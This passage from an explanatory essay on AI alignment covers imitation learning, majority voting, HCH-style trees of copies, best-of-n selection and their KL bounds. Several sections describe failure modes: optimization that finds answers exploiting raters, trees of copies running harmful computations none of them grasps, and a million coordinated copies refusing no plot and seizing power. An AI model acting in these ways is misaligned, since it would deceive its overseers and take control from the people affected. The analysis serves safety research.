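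Cunningham's result also depends on people writing about what they know. He conjectures that if both engineers wrote down guesses about every possible question, the imitator would learn the average of their views and do worse than each engineer in her own specialty. He says that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer.

In the best-known experiment on imitating a crowd, *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the moves in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a maximum rating, and named it after that limit: ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and results, without the board or the rules.

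They varied the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Near temperature 0, it always plays the most probable move. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that a vote over unlimited samples also returns the most probable answer, provided there is no tie. Low temperature can thus replace a very large vote among the players in the data, using far less compute.

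Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a perfect imitator of a mixed group can't outperform the group's best member at temperature 1, because it performs at the group's average. At a temperature of 0.001, however, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, measured over 300 games against a chess engine. For ChessFormer 1000, that is about 500 points above the strongest player it learned from, enough to score more than 90% of the points against such a player.

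The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For ChessFormer 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most common one.

ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players it imitated. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked variety, and they found that stronger groups' moves were less varied in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does. If so, voting removes a player's random mistakes, but these account for less of a stronger player's weakness. The researchers say the results show errors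 being averaged out and are not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, made the condition on diversity more exact. They trained a language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, drawn independently of the other experts' beliefs. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. The right answer usually won at temperature 0 because about a fifth of the experts agreed on it, while the rest were spread across different wrong answers.

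Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so this effect is not reliable. They therefore also tested experts who each knew at most a tenth of the facts but wrote mainly about their own subjects. With enough of these experts, the model again became highly accurate because most of the text on each subject came from people who knew it, which is the reason Cunningham gives.

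### A million steps without an error

Voting matters most in long chains of steps, where even a small error rate can ruin the result. Someone who makes one slip in a thousand steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps without error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

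The system used fresh calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept drawing answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the calls for the next move. It solved the whole puzzle without a wrong move.

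The mathematics comes from the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in which two players with equal stakes bet one coin at a time until one of them has lost everything. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer has the rest, a rule that waits for a lead of $k$ votes picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With one slip in a thousand and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of finishing the puzzle perfectly is about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task a thousand times longer would need only a slightly larger lead.

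This works only if the right move is the most common answer at every one of the million steps. A single misconception shared across the copies would ruin the run, and two results suggested that some errors were shared. One step took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was very long or badly formatted, since a model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to produce such answers. This is a mild kind of selection, based on the form of an answer rather than its results.

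The experiment tests only reliable execution, because the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues leave the harder problem of finding a strategy to future work, apart from promising early trials on multiplication. They also argue that small steps are safer, because each call gets little information and can affect little. But a copy of the engineer who sees only one disk, though she can't do much harm on her own initiative, also can't notice if the project as a whole is one she would refuse to join.

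### How far a vote moves the distribution

In a large vote, the most common answer nearly always wins. If its probability in the base distribution was $p$, voting makes it $1/p$ times as likely, and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. An answer that the engineer gives 30% of the time becomes at most about 3.3 times as likely, a divergence of 1.2 nats. On the pump question from the first section, her most common answer is to clean the filter, at 60%, so the ratio is about 1.7 and the divergence 0.5 nats, compared with a ratio of 100 for always disabling the pressure cut-off. Voting changes the distribution less than any other procedure that returns the same answer every time, because it returns the answer that was already the most likely.

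The bound also covers details that the copies don't vote on. Suppose 30% of the copies recommend the same repair, that recommendation wins, and the operators pick one of those copies' full reports at random. If one in a thousand of all the reports contains a dangerous instruction, the chance that the chosen report contains it is at most about 3.3 in a thousand.

But the ratio is small only when the copies choose among a few distinct answers. Two long reports almost never match word for word, so the most likely exact wording may have a probability far below one in a billion. Ratios also multiply over a chain of steps. With one slip per thousand steps, the small model would have had a probability of roughly $10^{-456}$ of producing the full Towers of Hanoi solution by itself, and voting made that solution almost certain. By this measure the pressure was very large, though all of it went into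 removing slips. For a chain that long, the ratio gives no useful guarantee. The case for safety then depends on whether the most common action at each step is harmless, and whether harmless steps add up to a harmless project.

On single questions, voting mostly makes an imitator safer. If one engineer in a hundred would disable the cut-off, a vote of 101 copies almost never would. Voting also removes the effects of momentary temptations and bad moods, but not of habits. If the engineer's most common answer is harmful, voting makes a frequent harm almost certain. *IRIS* (2026) tested how language models handle calculation errors in materials physics software. Each model faced the same 53 cases ten times, and adding votes hardly reduced harm because the models consistently chose the same wrong fixes.

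Voting can also remove randomness that protects people. The engineer says "I don't know" 29% of the time, but her copies never give that answer when they vote. A customs officer who opens one lorry in twenty at random deters smugglers, but if copies of the officer voted on each lorry, they would open none. The operators can recover some of this protection by calling a human when the vote is close, or by requiring more than a majority for risky actions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fitted a model to the votes of 28 language models, finds that shared errors can change which threshold is best and that they leave some risk of error however large the committee is.

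A vote among copies of the engineer can give her most common answer to every question, which avoids her occasional mistakes. This helps a great deal in a million-step task but very little on a problem she usually gets wrong. An AI that imitates many people can go further. Cunningham thinks that averaging and combining expertise can easily beat the best single person overall, but that beating the best person on each separate question takes something more, such as filling gaps between what different people know.

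On the pump question, voting makes the engineer less useful. Her single answers gain an average of 12.9 running hours a month, but the answer that wins the vote gains 10, because voting discards the redesigned intake along with the disabled cut-off. Only 10% of her answers propose the redesign, so adding copies makes it less likely to win. To select it, someone has to recognize that it is better, by scoring the answers instead of counting them.

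## Dividing work among coordinated copies

The engineer's copies could come up with the redesigned intake more often if they divided the problem. One could read the pump's log while another worked out why the pressure drops and a third priced the parts. A fourth would then read their findings and decide what to recommend. Nobody has to supply a score, because the fourth copy judges the findings as the engineer would.

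Any such group needs orchestration, the rules for assigning tasks to copies, passing on results and combining their work. People who have planned such groups disagree about whether to organize them like a firm or like a tree.

### A firm and a tree

Michael Cohen, whose proposal for billions of imitators appears in the first section, prefers to organize the copies like a firm. The operators give a goal to one copy, which acts as a manager. It starts more copies, gives each a job and reads their reports. If the work is too much for it to manage alone, it appoints other managers. Cohen prefers this structure because it is flexible. Intelligent managers can move computing power to where it helps most and change who reports to whom when communication breaks down.

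The tree comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who described it in 2016 and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but said it had plenty of problems.

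*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied this way of dividing up thought, describes how the copies work together. Each copy sees a workspace containing one question and can write sub-questions there. Each sub-question goes to a separate copy, which has the same kind of workspace and can ask sub-questions of its own. The answers appear in the workspace of the copy that asked. When a copy knows enough, it replies to the copy above it and stops working.

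If each copy asks $b$ sub-questions and there are $d$ levels below the top, the tree contains

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

copies. With ten sub-questions each and six levels below the top, that is 1,111,111 copies. If each works for at most a day, together they can do about 3,000 years of work. The whole tree finishes within a week, because the longest chain of copies waiting for one another has seven members.

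This calculation excludes the time a copy spends waiting for answers. Ought points out that if waiting counted, the entire tree would have to finish within her time limit, which would defeat the purpose. Real people get extra time to think while they wait, but operators can pause a copy so that she doesn't.

HCH has infinitely many levels, so nobody can build it, but developers could approach it by training. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers questions with the help of a model $M$. In imitative amplification, developers train the model to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, give the improved model to the person, and repeat:

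$$M_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k), \qquad \mathrm{HCH} = \mathrm{Amp}(\mathrm{HCH}).$$

$M_0$ imitates a person working alone, $M_1$ imitates a person who consults $M_0$, and each further round adds a level to the tree. Hubinger notes that reaching HCH would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

Cohen had a second reason for preferring his firm, though he cautioned that he might have misunderstood HCH. In HCH training, the real person consults the latest model, so she may end up doing only the manager's job. Developers would then stop collecting examples of the jobs below hers, such as making a spreadsheet that a manager can read. In Cohen's plan, the imitator calls in a human for any task where it expects to learn enough from her. His objection is fair, but it applies only if the copies are inexact.

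### One question through a small tree

Suppose the factory's owner asks the engineer's copy how to get more running time out of the pump. Call this copy the lead. She has ten minutes and doesn't know why the pump keeps stopping, so she proceeds as follows:

1. She sends the log to a second copy and asks when the pump stops. The answer is that it nearly always stops when the tank is less than a quarter full.
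2. She asks a third copy why a pump might lose pressure when the tank is low. That copy suspects air in the intake. She asks a fourth copy how high the intake sits, and a fifth how much water a pump of this size needs above its intake.
3. The fourth copy finds in the drawings that a quarter-full tank leaves 35 centimetres of water above the intake. The fifth says that the pump needs 50. The third copy therefore tells the lead that the pump is sucking in air.
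4. The lead asks a sixth copy what happens to a pump that runs with air in it, and learns that it may overheat and burst.
5. The lead recommends moving the intake lower and leaving the pressure cut-off alone.

None of these steps is hard for the engineer, though she would rarely finish them all in ten minutes. If the lead now recommends the redesign 80% of the time, that recommendation is eight times as likely as in the engineer's unaided answers. The improvement comes from the facts available to the lead, since each copy still writes what the engineer would write on reading the same workspace and so has a probability ratio of 1.

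The same copies could do harm if the lead asked different sub-questions. Suppose she asks for a list of every change that would keep the pump running, sends each item to a copy who estimates the hours it would gain, and asks another copy which estimate is largest. The largest is 90 hours, for item 14. If the lead reads item 14, she sees that it disables the cut-off and rejects it. But if the reply contains only the item's number and she forwards it to the maintenance crew, the tree's output is a change that the engineer recommends one time in a hundred. This can happen even when every copy answers honestly, because none of them was asked whether the change was safe.

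### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

An engineer can catch that mistake by reading the list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers behind the 2016 agenda that compared imitating an engineer with training a system to do engineering, thinks that on hard enough problems nobody in the tree could catch it. In a written exchange with Christiano, he gave an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A person's good will affects only what she understands. If she doesn't know what a step is for, she can't refuse it because of its purpose.
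2. A group can carry out a process that none of its members understands. Kind people could run a computer program by hand, each changing one symbol at a time according to a rule, and their kindness would have no effect on what the program does.
3. Some problems need ideas that no worker can learn in the time she has.
4. A group of such workers can solve those problems only by carrying out a process that none of them understands.
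5. So the good will of the workers does not reach the result, unless some further assumption makes sure that it does.

The second premise borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who understands no Chinese following written rules for Chinese symbols so well that the room he sits in seems to understand the language. Yudkowsky adds that the man can't use the room to order the food he likes. Christiano once described to him a system of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom sees the whole system. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and says Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps fair.

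Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks. It accounts for how the slope of the error changes in each direction without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that records those changes. He asks how any number of workers could invent this method if each starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stops existing. He chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. Workers who know only algebra can't tell whether someone is using the method for good or ill. If they do produce it, he thinks they must be operating a cleverer program that they don't understand.

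Yudkowsky grants that an exact copy of a person is as safe as the person, and he calls this the central interesting idea in Christiano's plan. He also thinks a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things. But he objects to cutting the work into one-day pieces, which the plan does because developers can record many people working for a day but few working for a month.

Christiano replied that he had never argued a system with well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble". He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. On this view, the engineers who compared running hours went wrong because they searched for the largest number, and a tree without that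 search would have been fine.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a tree could keep improving without an outside check on its work. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, improves by searching through possible moves, and the rules of Go determine who has won. A network that just plays better the longer it runs will settle on a move as best, and running it longer won't correct that choice if it's wrong. Christiano agreed that his method could do no better than letting a person think for as long as she liked, but he expected even people with little time to eventually converge on good enough answers.

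The fourth premise is the weakest. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, but the finished aircraft still reflects its designers' concern for the passengers, because the people who order each part know what it has to do and can test whether it does it. The lead in the pump example could use the answer she got even though she knew very little about air in intakes. A tree's final answer can reflect the good will of its copies if every copy understands the answers she gets well enough to tell whether they serve her question. Yudkowsky asked for a narrower assumption of this sort. This one is plausible for pumps, but he meant his example to show that it fails for harder work, where the answer uses concepts that the asker could not learn in a day.

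Christiano conceded that well-meaning copies can together carry out dangerous optimization, and that his plan would then not have solved the problem it started with. He thought the disagreement was about how far difficult thinking can be divided into simple pieces. He hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two men's intuitions differ.

### Experiments with divided work

Ought used the name *factored cognition* for solving a hard problem by splitting it into parts that each make sense alone. The first experiments used people. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a test that ran from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then handed notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

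One player recalled opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step. In a few cases, players spent their whole ten minutes reading. Players made the best progress when an earlier player had left a small job that needed no knowledge of the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. An organizer thought the experiment showed little about the larger question, because the difficulty might have come from the problems, the teams or the software. That seems right, and people in a relay also work one at a time, so a relay has the delays of a deep tree without the benefit of many branches.

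Around the same time, OpenAI's *amplifying ai training* reported results from trying the training method on machines, using five toy tasks, including finding the shortest path between two points on a network. The system learned from small steps, such as joining two short paths into a longer one, and never saw the right answers to whole problems. It performed about as well as a system trained directly on those answers. The researchers chose tasks they already knew how to divide, so the results don't show whether anyone can divide up the work of inventing a new method.

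There is much more data on teams of language models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent (a language model that acts in steps and uses tools) with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator divided the task and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. It kept the prompts and tools the same and gave each team about the same total number of steps as the single agent.

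The table shows how two kinds of team changed the average success rate, relative to one agent.

| Task | Agents working separately | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | about 0 |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50% |

On a sixth set of tasks, repairing real software, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. The financial questions divide well, because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Minecraft tasks, such as making a stone wall, don't divide well. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though both were immediately available, and so spent much of its budget on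 messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Counted by failed tasks, the teams' error rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The researchers' formula explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination.

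Because each team had roughly the same computing budget as one agent, the study shows whether dividing a fixed amount of work helps. But the owner of a million copies has far more computing power than one copy can use, since a single copy can run only so fast, and will accept a lot of waste if the answer improves. A financial task that gains 81% on a fixed budget might gain more on a larger one. The Minecraft tasks would presumably gain little, because they offer almost nothing for a second agent to do.

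Teams may also do badly because of how they communicate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the gains from adding agents can level off or reverse. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the reversal to agents having to read more and more of one another's messages. In its design, nobody assigns jobs. The agents publish findings in a shared store and read only a little of it at a time. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, the largest group tested. No task has to wait for a particular agent, so the others can continue when one fails.

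These agents had all been trained beyond prediction, so they are not imitators of people. The dependence on the task still carries over to imitators. A firm or tree of engineers should do well when the parts of a job can be done in parallel and poorly when each step depends on the last, as human firms do. None of these experiments required a group to invent an idea that no member could grasp, so they don't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about Hessian-free optimization.

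### When copies run a search

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relies on leaving dangerous optimization out of the tree, which may be hard if nothing restricts what the copies do. Developers can train each round of amplification in two ways. In imitation-based amplification, they train the model to give the answer that the person gives after consulting her copies. In approval-based amplification, they train it to give the answer that she would rate most highly after consulting them. Imitation looks clearly safer, because using her approval as a reward may produce answers that win approval without deserving it.

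William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that the two methods can end up in the same place. Suppose the person wants the best possible answer to a question $Y$. She can have her copies go through the possible answers one by one, ask of each answer $X$, "How good is answer $X$ to $Y$?", and keep the one with the highest rating. Write $M_2(X)$ for the rating that the group gives. With unlimited computation and perfect training, a model that imitates this procedure returns

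$$\arg\max_X M_2(X),$$

the answer with the highest rating of all, and so does a model trained on approval.

The pump example shows how much selection pressure exact copies can produce this way. The lead asks a thousand copies the original question, has other copies estimate the running hours for each answer, and passes on the answer with the highest estimate. The chance that at least one of the thousand answers disables the cut-off is 99.996%, and such an answer always gets the highest estimate. The engineer makes this recommendation only 1% of the time, so the group's probability ratio is nearly 100. This matches the ratio for the reward maximizer in the first section, even though each copy in the group still has a ratio of 1.

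Two commenters thought William_S was no longer describing imitation. Rohin Shah said the procedure was really reinforcement learning by random search, and that imitating the amplified person would mean collecting the answers she actually gives and training on those. Wei Dai added that if she searches only a little because she worries about safety, a good imitator should reproduce her restraint. William_S answered that he had in mind a person who is free to do anything she wants, including start such a search. Shah and Wei Dai are right that imitation doesn't require the search, but it can still include one, since an engineer with a hard problem and a thousand helpers might well ask them all for ideas and take the best.

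She would spot the dangerous winner on the pump question, but Wei Dai worried about questions where she wouldn't. A long enough search will find an answer that exploits some weakness in the people who rate it, such as a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. William_S agreed that this threatens both kinds of amplification. He hoped, in what he described as an IOU, that the group could examine each candidate more carefully as the number of candidates grew, so that it would eventually be good enough to reject every misleading answer.

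A group of copies can also run a program that none of them decided to run. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One winning comment, by Eric Langlois, concerned the safety measure of showing each copy in a tree only a small piece of the problem. Designers might do this because they fear that a message, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, could corrupt one copy, which would then pass it on to the others. The pieces would be too small to contain such a message.

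In a comment that Christiano awarded $3,000, Langlois pointed out that a tree built this way can still carry out any computation. Its messages can hold a program's memory and the current position in it, while each copy correctly answers a trivial question about which symbol comes next. An input that describes a harmful program could then make the tree run it without any copy reading anything objectionable. Langlois granted that a particular tree might never do this, but noted that computer systems acquire the ability by accident surprisingly often. He also credited William Saunders with the point that small pieces make such inputs harder for the group to notice. Smaller pieces may therefore make the tree as a whole less safe, even though they make each copy safer to use.

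Hubinger is more hopeful about imitation. Because HCH consists entirely of people, and developers can control what those people do, he thinks developers should be able to ensure that all the optimization comes from the people. That would rule out, for example, a process in which ideas are adopted because they spread well through the tree. He has argued elsewhere that there is a strong case that people who follow an instruction not to run arbitrary programs are safe. He says the end point of approval-based training can't be described in the same way, because a model that maximizes approval sits between each person and the next. He accepts that the people in the tree might follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

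A commenter objected that strict enough instructions can make any tree safe. For example, a tree whose members answer only simple arithmetic questions will never hurt anyone. So the claim that HCH is safe means little until someone says how useful it has to be. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view, saying that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be dangerous.

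That is a reasonable guess, but it gives up much of the gain beyond human usefulness. William Saunders would use imitation wherever the copies can solve a problem without a search, and approval only where they can't, which he suspects is the case for many problems. The instructions are also harder to enforce at the bottom of the tree than at the top, because the lead knows she is starting a search when she asks for a thousand ideas, but a copy who is asked "Which of these two numbers is larger?" can't tell whether the question is part of one.

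### A million loyal copies

Another commenter told Hubinger that human society is also made up only of humans, yet frequently does things no single intelligent person would decide to do. Cohen and Hutter's inherited-safety argument therefore has to be tested on groups.

Part of the argument carries over to a group of copies. If every copy is exact, a million copies behave just as a million identical engineers would in the same positions. But there have never been a million identical engineers, so nobody knows what they would do. The argument's first premise was that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, but those humans thought at ordinary speed and lived among others with roughly their own abilities. A million fast copies would have no equals, and they would direct all their work at whatever they agreed on.

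Copies of one person would probably agree on a lot, including whether to refuse an order. Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order or warn the other side. Suppose a plot needs a hundred helpers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.6%. Now suppose the helpers are all copies of one person, whose character settles whether she would refuse. If outsiders think there is a 5% chance that she would, the chance that every copy goes along is 95%. If she would refuse, every copy refuses. The safety of the group therefore depends on whether she would refuse, and her past is poor evidence of that because nobody has ever offered her this kind of power.

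People disagree about how a good person would handle that offer, and they are judging character without any precedent to go on. A commenter on the relay experiment thought that most humans with massive power over the universe would probably destroy themselves by accident, and possibly everyone else too. He said that even he, five years earlier, would have been unsafe to scale up, judged by his own values. Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist, would more or less trust Christiano with "the keys to the universe" and expect to get them back.

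The argument's second premise, that few rulers would accept human extinction, holds up better, because each of the million exact copies cares about the engineer's family as much as she does. But the premise covers only extinction. If the copies kept everyone alive and ruled them permanently according to one engineer's opinions, that would be consistent with everything Cohen and Hutter claim.

The objection about power applies more strongly to a firm than to a tree. Copies in a firm keep their jobs long enough to understand the whole project, which largely answers Yudkowsky's objection, but they can also earn money, make plans and hold positions. Copies in a tree answer one question and stop, so they can accumulate very little, and the power belongs to whoever acts on the tree's final answer.

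In either arrangement, the operators hold the power if the copies are loyal to them rather than to one another. Cohen thought the operators could keep it, partly because making the copies happy would take only a little computation. He also called the setup "a dictator's dream". Both judgements seem correct, and the second is a reason to ask who the operators are.

Operators could restore some of the disagreement found in human groups by imitating many different people, some of whom would refuse a bad order even if others obeyed. They could also require copies of several people to approve any important step. A mixed group would argue more and work more slowly, so operators in a hurry would have a reason to use a million copies of the most compliant person available.

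## Choosing the best of many samples

An operator can also get the redesigned intake without organizing the engineer's copies at all. She asks many copies the pump question, keeps them apart as she would for a vote, and picks the best answer instead of the most common one. This procedure, best-of-$n$, has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ answers to the question from the imitator, each independently of the others.
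2. Give every answer a score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-$n$ uses the imitator only in the first step, to generate answers by ordinary imitation. Reward training uses scores to change a model's weights, but best-of-$n$ doesn't change them. The imitator writes its answers before anyone scores them, and the scores don't affect how it answers the next question. However, the operator has to draw $n$ samples every time and still needs a way to score them.

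Where an objective test exists, it is usually the most trustworthy score. A computer can run software against test cases, and a proof checker can confirm every line of a formal proof. But some tests are too slow to repeat for a thousand candidates. Testing a pump repair, for example, means making the repair and waiting a month. Scoring candidates with a learned model takes much less time and effort. Developers collect people's ratings of many answers and train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a new one.

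A person can also read the answers herself, but reading a thousand answers at two minutes each would take her 33 hours. An imitated person running at 100 times human speed would take 20 minutes. If the imitated person is another copy of the engineer, she would also reject the disabled cut-off. If she finds it hard to score the answers, she can compare them two at a time, and a knockout tournament among a thousand answers takes 999 comparisons.

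### How much the best sample gains

Suppose the quality of the engineer's answers to some question follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let $\varphi(x)$ be its density at $x$ standard deviations above her average, and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a single answer falls below that point. Any of the $n$ answers can be the best, and the other $n-1$ must then fall below it, so the best answer lies on average

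$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

standard deviations above her average. This comes to about 1.5 for 10 samples, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For very large $n$ it grows like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is extremely slow. The first ten samples gain a standard deviation and a half, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 costs 9,000 more samples and gains about 0.6. Reaching 5 standard deviations would take about two million.

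If the engineer's redesigns add 40 running hours a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 1,000 adds about 72 hours and the best of 10,000 about 79. The standard deviation measures how much her own answers to one question vary. Selection depends on this variation, which voting removes, so the operator has little to select from if the engineer gives nearly the same answer every time, and more if the AI imitates many people.

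Those figures hold only if the score measures quality perfectly. If score and quality are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain in quality is half as large. The bell curve is also a guess. It matters most far from the average, where there is the least evidence for it, because nobody has ever read ten thousand independent answers by one engineer to one question.

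We can also measure the gain without assuming a bell curve, by the probability that the best of $n$ answers beats one fresh answer. All $n+1$ answers come from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, the fresh one is the best of them with probability $1/(n+1)$. The selected answer wins with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 90% with nine samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this figure as an upper bound, because ties can lower it.

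### How far selection moves the distribution

Best-of-$n$ can return an answer $y$ only if $y$ appears among the $n$ draws. Each draw is $y$ with probability $b(y)$, its probability in the base distribution, so the chance that at least one of them is $y$ is at most $n \times b(y)$. No output can therefore become more than $n$ times likelier than it was:

$$\frac{p_n(y)}{b(y)} \le n.$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the samples are scored, so the limit holds even if the score is chosen badly or maliciously. It also applies to any class of outputs. If one in a million of the engineer's reports contains a dangerous instruction, the chance that the best of a thousand contains one is at most one in a thousand. There is no matching limit on how much rarer selection can make an output, and it can make her ordinary answers disappear.

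Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best draw scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ draws do, so when no two outputs have the same score,

$$p_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

For the pump question, with running hours as the score, this gives a 59% chance that the best of ten answers is the redesign and a 10% chance that it is the disabled cut-off. The chance of getting the redesign peaks at about 73%, with 23 samples. Beyond that, more samples mostly replace the redesign with the disabled cut-off, because the score counts only running hours.

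For the KL divergence, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive it, replace each answer by its rank $u$, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. A single draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \; du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

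since the last integral equals $-1/n$. The table puts the gain beside its price.

| Samples | Gain in standard deviations | Highest possible probability ratio | KL divergence in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10,000 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

The formula is exact only when ranks form a continuum, so that no answer repeats and no two answers tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general an upper bound, though many researchers had treated it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a source gives two outputs equally often and one scores higher. Drawing more samples can at most make that output certain, which is a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.7 nats, but the formula keeps growing. The formula also overstates the divergence in the pump example, where the true value for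 a thousand samples scored by hours is about 4.6 nats, the same as for always disabling the cut-off.

For long texts, the formula is usually close. If no exact wording has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With 1,000 samples and $\delta$ equal to one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats.

Best-of-$n$ diverges from the original distribution little more than it must for the quality it gains. If quality is normally distributed, any procedure that raises its average by $g$ standard deviations has a KL divergence of at least $g^2/2$. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations, which requires at least 5.3 nats, and best-of-$n$ has a divergence of 5.9. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-$n$ achieved a better trade-off between success and divergence than reward training with a KL penalty.

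Both methods make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward training with a penalty aims to multiply each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, while best-of-$n$ multiplies it by a factor that grows with the output's rank. An operator who uses best-of-$n$ instead of reward training is therefore still applying optimization pressure, but she knows the upper limit on that pressure because she knows how many samples she drew.

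### Asking a predictor for a high standard

With a base model, it seems possible to avoid drawing many samples. The operator can begin a document by stating that the repair plan below won a national engineering prize. If the model predicts well, it should continue with the sort of plan that wins prizes.

For an exact predictor, this is the same operation as sampling until a plan is good enough to win. Let $A$ be the set of answers that meet the standard, and let $b(A)$ be the chance that a single answer does. The operator draws answers one at a time and stops at the first that belongs to $A$. She ends with a particular answer $y$ in $A$ if it comes first, or if one failure comes before it, or two failures, and so on. The total probability is

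$$b(y)\left[1 + (1-b(A)) + (1-b(A))^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{b(y)}{b(A)} = b(y \mid A).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of $y$ given that the answer meets the standard, which is what the predictor returns when it conditions on the statement about the prize. Every acceptable answer becomes $1/b(A)$ times as likely, and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/b(A))$. If one answer in a thousand meets the standard, the ratio is 1,000 and the divergence is 6.9 nats, about one nat more than for the best of a thousand samples.

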